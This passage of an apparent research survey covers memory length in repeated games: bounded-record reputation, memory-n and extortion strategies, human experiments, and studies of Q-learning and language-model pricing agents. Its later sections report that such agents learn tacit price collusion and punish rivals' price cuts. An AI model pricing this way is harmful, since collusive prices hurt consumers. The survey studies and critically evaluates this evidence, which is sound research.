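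After a betrayal, the opportunist chooses at random between rebuilding trust and cheating again. After each betrayal, it must act honestly K times in a row to clear its record. It then cheats the buyer who trusts it most. Buyers somewhat trust even a known opportunist, because it sometimes acts honestly to improve its record. They trust a seller with a clean record more, although an opportunist with such a record is certain to cheat them.

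This makes sense for buyers because few opportunists reach a clean record when K is large. Suppose 10% of sellers are honest by nature, K is 50, and buyers think a seller with a clean record has at most a 90% chance of being honest. An opportunist would then have less than a 90% chance of acting honestly in each period, so it would have a clean record at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the time. More than 95% of sellers with clean records would then be honest by nature, which contradicts the assumption. μ therefore approaches 1 as K grows.

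This puts a floor under the seller's payoff. For any ε > 0 and any initial chance that the seller is honest, there is a record length beyond which the seller's average payoff after every history is at least

(1 − δᴷ) × (payoff from honesty without trust) + δᴷ × (payoff from honesty with full trust) − ε.

The formula reflects a seller's option, at any time, to act honestly for K periods even if nobody trusts it and then benefit from a clean record. If honesty is worth 0 without trust and 3 with full trust, then with K = 50 and ignoring ε, the floor is about 1.82 at δ = 0.99 and 2.85 at δ = 0.999. A clean record is more convincing when it is longer, but a seller who has cheated also needs more patience to earn one.

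Pei contrasts this with the standard theory of reputation, in which buyers see everything their predecessors saw. That theory gives no meaningful floor that holds after every history. Here the floor applies even to a seller that has just cheated, because the betrayal will eventually disappear from its record. But the cycle depends on mixed strategies, and Pei uses it as one of the examples for asking how robust such equilibria are.

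## Memory length in evolution and in experiments with people

Researchers study which equilibria agents reach by letting strategies compete in simulated populations or by paying people to play. They have used both methods to test whether agents cooperate more when they remember more rounds, and the results don't fully agree.

The simulations mostly use memory-n strategies, which list the probability of cooperating after each possible history of the last n rounds. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so the list has 4ⁿ numbers. Tit-for-tat, for example, remembers one round, and its four numbers are 1 for the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated and 0 for the two in which the other player defected. A player who remembers two rounds needs 16 numbers, and one who remembers three needs 64. Even if every probability must be 0 or 1, there are 16 strategies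 for one round, 65,536 for two and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for three.

### Why a longer memory may bring no advantage

Lin, Tang and colleagues showed that a player never needs a longer memory window than its opponent's to play a best reply to the opponent's fixed strategy. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved more generally that a player with a longer memory than its opponent can always switch to some strategy with the opponent's shorter memory without changing either player's long-run average payoff.

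Suppose player 1 reacts only to player 2's last move, and player 2 repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect. To follow this cycle, player 2 has to remember its last two moves. If it could remember only one, it could toss a coin to choose its next move after cooperating, and always cooperate after defecting. On average, it would still cooperate in two-thirds of rounds, and each pair of successive moves would be as common as before. Player 1's average behaviour would also stay the same, because it reacts only to the last move.

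The general proof works the same way. It groups the rounds by the recent moves that both players remember, then calculates how often the player with the longer memory cooperated in each group. A strategy that cooperates with that probability after the same moves produces the same outcomes, because the opponent's next move doesn't depend on anything older.

Press and Dyson's theorem is consistent with the earlier example from matching pennies, in which a player who remembered 100,000 rounds beat one who remembered five. The winner needed the extra memory to learn its opponent's rule, and a player who already knew the rule could have won with five rounds of memory. Press and Dyson proved that a short strategy exists that does as well as a long one, but a player may need a long memory to find it.

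The theorem also assumes a fixed opponent. The short strategy that replaces a long one can differ from one opponent to the next, so a longer memory may still matter in a population where new strategies keep appearing. The theorem compares long-run averages, so it doesn't cover players who discount the future.

### Forcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson used their theorem to study how strategies that remember only one round fare against opponents with any length of memory. They discovered a family of strategies, which they called zero-determinant, that let one player enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. The name comes from the matrix algebra in the proof, but the running game needs only simple arithmetic, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

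Suppose player 1 cooperates 60% of the time after player 2 cooperates and never after it defects. If player 2 cooperates in a share y of rounds, player 1 cooperates in 0.6y of them. Their average payoffs are

player 1: 1 + 3y − 0.6y = 1 + 2.4y

player 2: 1 + 3(0.6y) − y = 1 + 0.8y.

Player 1's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is therefore always three times player 2's. Player 2's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which yields payoffs of 3.4 for player 1 and 1.8 for player 2. Press and Dyson call this extortion. Player 2 can resist only by refusing to cooperate, which hurts both players, and hoping that player 1 will change its strategy.

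The rule from the gift game, which always rewards cooperation and forgives two-thirds of defections, is also a zero-determinant strategy. It gives the other player an average of 3 whatever that player does. A player who lowers the probabilities of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection by the same amount can fix the other's payoff at any level down to 1.

According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, extortionate strategies don't come to dominate evolving populations. This may be because extortioners do badly against each other. When two of the extortioners above meet in the running game, they soon happen to defect in the same round and then defect forever, getting 1 each. A player who forgives two-thirds of defections gets about 1.67 against an extortioner, so once extortioners are common, this player does better against them than they do against each other.

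*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) studied players with different memory capacities and found that more complex sets of strategies often lose to simpler ones. But the group does best if everyone uses the complex set, so choosing how much to remember becomes a social dilemma.

### How longer memories can spread anyway

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, asked how many strategies can sustain cooperation. In their game, players contribute to a common pool, which grows and is divided equally among them. Players remember how often they and the others contributed in the last m rounds. A cooperative strategy is robust if, once the whole population uses it, selection never favours a mutant that doesn't sustain cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin calculated the chance that a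 randomly chosen cooperative strategy is robust, and did the same for strategies that sustain defection. They checked the results by drawing a million strategies and testing them against 100,000 random mutants.

In two-player games, robust cooperation becomes more common relative to robust defection as memory grows. Stewart and Plotkin explain that a longer memory lets players punish rare deviations from what everyone else does. This helps cooperators, who can punish a rare defector by withholding contributions, but does little for defectors because they already withhold them.

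They then let memory length evolve in a population of ten. Everyone began with a memory of one round, and mutations could lengthen or shorten it by one round. Each contribution of 1 added 1.2 to the pool, so in a two-player game a contributor gave up 0.4 to give the other player 0.6. In these games defectors dominated at first, but memory soon grew and cooperators replaced them. Average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in a single game, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defection stayed dominant. All ten then receive equal shares of the pool, so whoever contributes less always earns more, and the others can't change this by withholding their own contributions.

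These results are compatible with Press and Dyson's theorem. Nothing helps a mutant against a robust strategy, including a longer memory. But populations often drift to strategies that aren't robust, and mutants with longer memories are better at invading those. If memory itself reduces fitness, the simulated populations evolve an intermediate memory length and cooperate less.

### Punishing for one round or two

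*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) looks for strategies that do well and sets three requirements for them: players should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to it soon after a mistake, and respond to a one-sided defection by defecting for k rounds. The paper proves that any strategy with these properties is equivalent to an "all-or-none" strategy, which cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everybody cooperated or nobody did. For two players, this is k-round punishment, which is the same as win-stay, lose-shift when k = 1.

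If a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains b, patient players with k rounds of memory can sustain this strategy when b/c is at least (k+1)/k. The ratio must be at least 2 with one round of memory, 1.5 with two and about 1.33 with three. The running game has a ratio of 3, so one round is enough.

Hilbe and colleagues also tested all 65,536 deterministic two-round strategies against one another, with each player making the wrong move 1% of the time. Only 11 were strict equilibria that sustained cooperation. Four of these were equivalent to punishing for two rounds, four were equivalent to punishing for one round, and three punished for one round after a delay.

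| Punishment | Lowest b/c with 1% errors | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One round | about 2.04 | about 97% |
| Two rounds | about 1.53 | about 95% |

The trade-off is the same as with false alarms. At a ratio of 1.7, only players who punish for two rounds can sustain cooperation in this way. At a ratio of 3, one round is enough, and a second only prolongs the retaliation after each mistake. About 2% of rounds contain a mistake by one of the players, so each extra round of punishment lowers cooperation by roughly two percentage points.

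Selection doesn't necessarily favor the shorter punishment, even when it would be enough to sustain cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations that started with 100 unconditional defectors and introduced ten million random mutants one after another, with an error rate of 0.1%. Among players with two rounds of memory, cooperation rose sharply once the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded 1.5. Players with one round of memory reached substantial cooperation only above 2. At a ratio of 3, the most successful strategies for players with two rounds of memory still resembled punishing for two rounds, although those players could have used win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes for one.

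A player with one round of memory can imitate a longer punishment by forgiving less often. If it forgives each defection with probability 1/(k+1), it punishes a permanent defector for k rounds on average before cooperating again, and it resists defectors at the same b/c ratio as an all-or-none player with k rounds of memory. But unconditional cooperators do equally well in a population of these players, so they can spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. All-or-none players prevent this because, after defecting by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, they keep exploiting it.

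### How much each defection should count

A longer memory doesn't have to mean a harsher response. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) examines players who react only to the other player's last n moves. It looks for "partner" strategies, which never defect first and give the other player no reason to defect, even if that player has a longer memory. If players react only to the number of defections they remember, a partner strategy must lower the probability of cooperation by at least c/(nb) for each remembered defection.

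In the running game, c/b is 1/3, which gives these upper limits on the probability of cooperating:

| Rounds remembered | No defections | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% | – | – |
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 67% | – |
| 3 | 100% | 89% | 78% | 67% |

A defection gains 1 and stays in the window for n rounds. In each of those rounds, it lowers the chance of receiving 3 by 1/(3n), for an expected loss of 1/n. The losses add up to exactly 1, however long the window is. With more memory, players can spread the same punishment over more rounds and react mildly to any single defection.

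A strategy that ignores isolated defections can be exploited. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, which should help it tolerate mistakes, but an opponent who defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 3.5.

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated the evolution of strategies in populations of 100, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. They tested ten million mutants for memories of one and two rounds, and twenty million for three. Cooperation increased with memory length and was high only when partner strategies were common. The successful two-round strategies reacted more strongly to a defection in the last round than to one in the round before, although the two count equally in the equilibrium conditions. This is because evolved strategies are only approximately partners, and approximate partners last longer if they punish immediately.

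The benefit of memory shrank when players could count defections but ignored their timing. Hilbe and colleagues similarly found that longer memories, of up to three rounds, hardly increased cooperation among players who only counted. They conclude that players use history partly to coordinate again after cooperation breaks down, which requires knowing when it broke down. Stewart and Plotkin's players also only counted, yet they clearly benefited from memory. Their populations were a tenth of the size and the gains from cooperation were smaller, so the strength of the effect probably depends on such details.

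Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, considers two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other. Among deterministic one-round strategies, only grim trigger, permanent defection and win-stay, lose-shift can be stable when both players use them. Ueda proves that they stay stable if the players can learn strategies with longer memories, so more memory adds possible outcomes without removing the bad ones. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of deterministic three-round strategies. A tiny fraction of them cooperate with their own kind but never let an opponent earn more than they do. One of these, CAPRI, outcompeted other strategies in simulations under a wide range of conditions.

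### What people do when they see more of the past

It is hard to vary how much people remember, so in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made partners anonymous and displayed the history on a screen. They had 368 students in Beijing play 150 rounds in groups of eight, with a randomly chosen partner from the group each time. Before each choice, students saw what they and that partner had done in their last L meetings, where L ranged from 0 to 4 depending on the session. The payoffs were 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.

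About half of the choices were cooperative at the start of every session. Without history, cooperation fell to about 10%. With one to four rounds of history, it dipped and then recovered to more than 50%. It was highest with two rounds, at about 60% over the second half of the experiment.

The theory of punishment predicts the large difference between no history and some history, since a player who can't recognise a partner can't punish them. Cooperation peaked at two rounds of history, but the experiment doesn't establish that two rounds are best. Ma and colleagues report that cooperation was significantly higher with two rounds than with none or four, but they don't report that it was significantly higher than with one or three. The experiment does suggest that more history can eventually reduce cooperation.

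The students' choices show how this could happen. Between 70% and 80% of them mostly matched what their partner had usually done. After a history of mutual cooperation, the more rounds they saw, the less likely they were to defect. But after a history of mutual defection, those who saw only one round were more likely to try cooperating again than those who saw two or more. A longer history made both mutual cooperation and mutual defection more stable, and most pairs ended up in one or the other.

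Ma and colleagues explain the peak with a model in which remembered defections weigh more heavily than remembered cooperation. The model fits well, but it has two adjustable parameters and they fitted it to only a handful of cooperation rates. They also suggest that human working memory may have stayed small because a larger one would have made cooperation harder. This goes far beyond their evidence, which comes from one game and concerns what people saw on a screen, not what they could remember.

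The simulations conflict with these results less than they seem to. Evolution in the simulations tries millions of mutant strategies and can produce ones that use a longer history to punish more mildly or at better times. The students met each partner only about 21 times and seem to have held old defections against that partner. Their moves also never went wrong by accident. Glynatsi and colleagues note that in experiments with such accidents, people often look further back to interpret a partner's latest defection. A long history can then help them forgive, because one defection after many rounds of cooperation looks like a mistake.

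Other experiments make it harder for people to use their memory. In Milinski and Wedekind's *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1998), subjects had to find matching pairs among 32 cards while they played the prisoner's dilemma, which impaired their strategic choices. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner’s dilemma* (Soutschek and Schubert, 2015) reports three experiments that separated two demands on memory. Having to keep other information in mind didn't impair subjects' use of strategies, but having to update it repeatedly did. This makes sense for a strategy like tit-for-tat, which requires a player to replace the remembered move in every round.

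Distraction can affect punishment as well as cooperation. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) reports an experiment in which players could punish their partner after both had chosen. Players who had to classify tones at the same time cooperated and punished less. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (2016), found no such effect in a game where partners moved one after the other.

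## Pricing algorithms that punish from a short price history

Researchers can set exactly how much of the past a pricing algorithm takes into account, whereas they can only estimate this for a person. They can also interrupt the algorithm at any point, make it depart from its usual pricing and record how its rival reacts. They can therefore use repeated price competition to test directly whether artificial agents learn to punish.

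### Why high prices need a threat

In the standard game, two firms set prices simultaneously in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers lean towards the cheaper product but don't all switch to it, and some buy nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

E₁/(E₁ + E₂ + 1), where Eᵢ = exp[(2 − pᵢ)/0.25].

With 100 customers, this gives the following profits:

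| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The Nash equilibrium price of the one-round game is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Undercutting is thus equivalent to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger, with 1.47 as the punishment price, can keep both prices at 1.92 when δ is at least about 0.4. Economists usually use "collusion" only for high prices that depend on a threat of punishment.

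### Learning from one past period

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of algorithms play this game using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. A situation is defined only by the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations, and each algorithm makes 3,375 estimates. The algorithms start with no information about demand or their rival, and nobody instructs them to collude.

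After each period, an algorithm updates one estimate:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The discount factor is 0.95. Suppose an algorithm's estimate for a price is 600, it earns 30 by charging that price, and its highest estimate for the situation that follows is 620. Its new estimate for the price is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 620), or about 603. At first the algorithms choose prices at random, but they gradually switch to the price with the highest estimate. Each of the 1,000 sessions ran until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

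Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the profit at the one-round equilibrium and 100% is the profit at the monopoly price. The gain averaged 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across other learning settings. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Two further experiments suggest that the threat of punishment matters. Algorithms that remembered no prices, and so couldn't punish, gained little more than they would have by rounding the equilibrium price up to the nearest available one. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, of which rounding could explain about 12 points. The gain rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that δ also affects how well the algorithms learn.

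### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone don't show that the algorithms would punish a price cut, because they may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. In an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, for example, Q-learning firms kept output low, and therefore prices high, even when they had no memory or gave no weight to future profits.

Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the learning had ended, then forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period to the level that maximised its immediate profit. Both algorithms then followed their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price too, and the deviation was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases. It would usually have been profitable if the high prices were just a failure to learn. In one example, the rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after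 five to seven periods.

The deviator also kept its price low in the period after the cut, even though its rival had not yet reacted when the deviator chose that price. It thus took part in its own punishment, as players do in Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player construction.

The punishment lasts longer than the algorithms' one-period memory because they can tell from the last pair of prices how far it has progressed. After a pair of very low prices, they set a slightly higher pair, and so on until prices return to their usual level. Barlo and colleagues' players used small differences in their actions in the same way, and Calvano and colleagues cite that work to argue that having many possible prices can substitute for a longer memory. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, which would not have survived the random experimentation during learning.

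### High prices from incomplete learning

Critics argue that algorithms can keep prices high without any threat of punishment, because they learn badly. John Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted algorithms price competitively if they also update their estimates for prices they didn't charge. In a simulated financial market in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), for example, Q-learning traders restricted their trading almost as much as a cartel would. But when the researchers forced one trader to deviate, its rival did not react, and the deviation was profitable. The traders had stopped trying aggressive trades because random noise had made them look bad.

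Calvano and colleagues replied in a later paper that collusion in their pricing game is "genuine", because the algorithms react to forced price cuts and collude less when they discount the future more. The researchers distinguish genuine collusion from "spurious" high prices, which can arise when the algorithms start with overly optimistic estimates.

Tran and Yu support this view for the pricing game. They point out that even a firm that cares only about its current profit lowers its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut, so a test for punishment should look for a larger response. Their Q-learning algorithms lowered their prices by 130% of the cut, and the deviator lost money.

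Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, disagree. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and reproduced the original pattern, with the forced cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then ran further tests on the same pairs:

- **Forcing a price rise.** When one algorithm raised its price, the rival cut its own in 960 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. This is compatible with punishment, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. Players who use win-stay, lose-shift also defect after any mismatch.
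- **Starting from other prices.** In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point, so the return after a forced cut tells us little. But it doesn't rule out punishment either, since win-stay, lose-shift also leads back to cooperation after every history.
- **Changing partners.** When algorithms from different pairs met without further learning, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. The agreement therefore belongs to the pair. However, algorithms that were used to different prices might also treat each other's normal price as a deviation.
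- **Finding the best deviation.** An algorithm that could cut its price in any number of periods, and knew how its partner would respond, could gain 17.5% on average. In all but one of the pairs, at least one algorithm could gain.

The last result is the hardest to reconcile with deterrence. It suggests that the algorithms keep prices high because they haven't found the profitable deviations, even though the most obvious deviation would be punished. But in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and the algorithms lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best reply. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso restarted the game from random prices every 10,000 periods. They checked this with only five pairs trained in the original way.

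### What learning can sustain

Whatever these particular algorithms learned, Q-learning can sustain real punishment with a short memory. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove this for algorithms that use only the last ℓ rounds. In words, their result for Q-learning is:

If players' estimates start close enough to the correct values for any strict subgame-perfect equilibrium that uses only the last ℓ rounds, and the players learn in small enough steps, their estimates will probably always favour the equilibrium strategies. Closer starting estimates and smaller steps can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

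They prove a similar result for gradient learning, in which players gradually shift towards whatever raises their payoff. Together with Barlo and colleagues' folk theorem for bounded memory, this result implies that patient learners can sustain approximately any feasible payoffs above the minmax payoffs in pure strategies.

However, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium learners will find. In the running prisoner's dilemma with δ above 1/2, two Q-learners will probably stay near win-stay, lose-shift if they start close enough to it, and the same is true of permanent defection. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open how close the learners must start and how fast they converge. Their claim that collusion is "an inherent feature" of learning by several agents therefore goes further than their proof.

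The theorem does not explain the pricing experiments either. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms started from estimates based on random play, used a fixed learning rate rather than a shrinking one, and rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Language models with 100 periods of prices

Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods of training, which would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Language models can start setting prices from written instructions, without this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested them in the same pricing game in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and the paper's latest version, from August 2026, adds results for a newer model.

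In each period, the model receives the prices, its own sales and its own profits for the last 100 periods, along with two files of notes, "plans" and "insights", that it wrote in the previous period. The notes can carry forward facts from more than 100 periods ago, as the states of a finite automaton can. The model isn't given the demand formula and can communicate with its rival only through prices.

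Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 periods per run. Both sets told it to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated this goal and warned against undermining profitability, while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. With the second set, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods and profits averaged 28.6. The first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level.

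In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits 27.2, about halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly levels. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) similarly reports that some ways of deploying language models lead to prices near the one-round equilibrium, while others sustain higher prices.

### Do the language models punish?

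Fish and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the models use threats, the first of which comes from the models' notes. Of 88,419 sentences in the models' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to early periods of each run, replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased the insights. The models set prices 0.039 higher on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much, so the effect doesn't come only from erasing the other notes. This shows that planning to avoid a price war can raise prices, but not that the rival would start one.

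The second kind of evidence is that prices moved together. After a rival's price fell by 1, a model's next price was lower by about 0.10 under the first set of instructions and 0.02 under the second. Fish and colleagues say this is consistent with reward and punishment. But both figures are well below the 0.29 to 0.44 that Tran and Yu calculate for a firm that maximizes only its current profit. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from ordinary play and the second from calculated best replies, but such a weak response is poor evidence of punishment.

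Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly by copying a running market, forcing a price cut in one copy and comparing the two. They used the same random seeds in both copies so that, as far as possible, only the cut could cause a difference. They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals, and then paired it with a copy of itself:

| Algorithm | Profit gain | Rival's response, as a share of the cut | Did the deviation pay? |
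|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 86% | 130% | No |
| GPT-5.2, Fish and colleagues' set-up | 27% | 101% | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b, Fish and colleagues' set-up | 18% | 23% | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against its own copy | 10% | 0% | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 96% | 0% | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | 96% | 100% | No |

Of the nine untrained language-model agents tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished, and only two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. When the researchers multiplied the currency unit by ten, gpt-oss-20b's prices changed relative to the equilibrium. No equilibrium depends on the currency unit, so the model must have been following some simpler rule.

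The last two rows of the table show why a profit measure can't replace the forced cut. Both pairs earned almost the monopoly profit. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned that undercutting brings retaliation, but not how to retaliate, so its copies kept prices high although either could have gained by cutting. The model trained against an undercutting rival had learned to match price cuts, so its copies could deter some cuts. However, a 10% cut was unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

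No model learned to wage the harsher price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, because the models rarely tried one during training. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the model learned to wage them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like the forced ones.

It is unclear how much the models' notes contribute to punishment, because Fish and colleagues tested erasing them only for a monopolist, which has no rival to punish. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept both files of notes, but in only six without them, even though it could still see the last 100 periods of sales and profits.

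## Language-model agents with a limited view of the past

The pricing experiments gave language models a fixed history of 100 periods. Other researchers have varied how many past rounds the models see in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. They often find that the models cooperate less when they see more past rounds.

### How the past reaches a language model

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (2026), Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki explain that their program therefore supplies the whole relevant history as text each time an agent has to choose. The context window limits the text in each call, but simple games rarely come near that limit. Eighty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma take about 3,000 characters. Agents in these experiments therefore have short memories because the researchers chose to limit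 them. In longer tasks, developers have to decide what to do with history that no longer fits.

The simplest solution is to cut the oldest rounds from the prompt, which gives the model bounded recall. If the prompt includes the round number, the model can also use it, as Mailath and Olszewski's players do.

The model can instead write a summary and update it after every round. It then resembles a finite automaton, with the summary as its state. The number of possible states is hardly a constraint, since 100 letters and spaces can form about 10¹⁴³ different summaries. Errors in copying the important facts matter more, and the theory of automata assumes they never happen.

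Alternatively, a program can store every round and search for relevant ones before each call. No round is lost, but the language model receives only a selection, like the agents in Heller and Mohlin's model, who see a sample of a partner's past. Their samples are random, whereas a search for "betrayal" would return mostly defections. If two players retrieve different rounds, neither knows what the other has seen, the same difficulty players face under private monitoring.

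Since every call starts from nothing, we could regard each one as a new agent. Whether it behaves like a new generation depends on what it sees and whose payoffs it cares about:

- If each call receives the recent history and an instruction to maximise the total payoff of the whole game, the calls together act as one long-lived player with bounded recall.
- If a fresh instance takes over with only a note from its predecessor, but still pursues the same total payoff, the instances resemble Anderlini and colleagues' dynasties.
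- If each instance cares only about its own payoff and later instances see only the last few acts, the instances are like the generations in the gift game. Bhaskar's impossibility theorem would then apply if they acted one at a time, met its other conditions and reasoned perfectly.

The experiments below are mostly of the first kind.

### Cooperation with windows of 0 to 80 rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. In each game, copies of one model played each other and saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran every combination three times, for up to 500 rounds. They told the models to maximise their long-run payoff and said that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice. They played four games:

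- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 300 for a lone defector, 200 for mutual cooperation, 100 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant 2 less. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
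- **Trust game.** Both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. One of them can get 20 by betraying the other, who then gets nothing.

In all four games, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter a single defection at a discount factor of 0.99. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defector gains 100 and then loses about 197. A window of two rounds should therefore be long enough to support cooperation. A longer window need not reduce cooperation, because players who see 80 rounds can still follow a rule that uses only the last two.

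With no history, the models cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Seeing a round or two usually raised cooperation sharply. But as the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation often fell again:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
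| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

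Liu and colleagues count a decline in cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and call it the "memory curse". The decline ranges from 3 percentage points for Mistral-7B in the trust game to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time at every window of one round or more. No model avoided the decline in every game. Even Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated almost perfectly in three games, largely stopped cooperating in the trust game.

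In some cases, cooperation rates fell much more sharply than payoffs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. Players get 5 each if both always claim 5, and 2 each if both always claim 2. The model's copies had apparently settled on claiming 4, which counts as defection in the study.

The decline is more serious in the public goods game, where GPT-OSS-120B's average payoff fell from 1.38 to 1.02. The payoff is 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.

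### How a few defections take over

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline begins with occasional defections caused by the randomness in the models' output. These provoke retaliation, and a long window keeps the record of both in view for many rounds. False alarms had a similar effect on players who punish for as long as they remember an offence, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell much faster:

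| Window | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment as long as the window, 5% false alarms | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 92% | 85% | 36% | 23% |

One possible reason is that the model, unlike the rule in the first row, counts mutual defection as another offence, so its punishment can continue indefinitely.

The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. With 20 rounds of history in the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it would contribute only after both opponents had contributed together. Since all three players were copies of the same model, each could end up waiting for the other two. With only two rounds of history in the trust game, Gemma-3-12B decided to break the pattern by cooperating after a defection. With 80 rounds, it noted that the other player kept defecting and decided to do the same.

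Liu and colleagues also counted words in over 378,000 pieces of such reasoning. As the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B used words such as "trust" and "mutual" 57% less often, and words such as "betray" and "risk" slightly less often. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future. These counts don't show what caused the defections, because once two players are defecting in every round, they have less cooperation to write about, whatever started the breakdown.

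### Replacing the history

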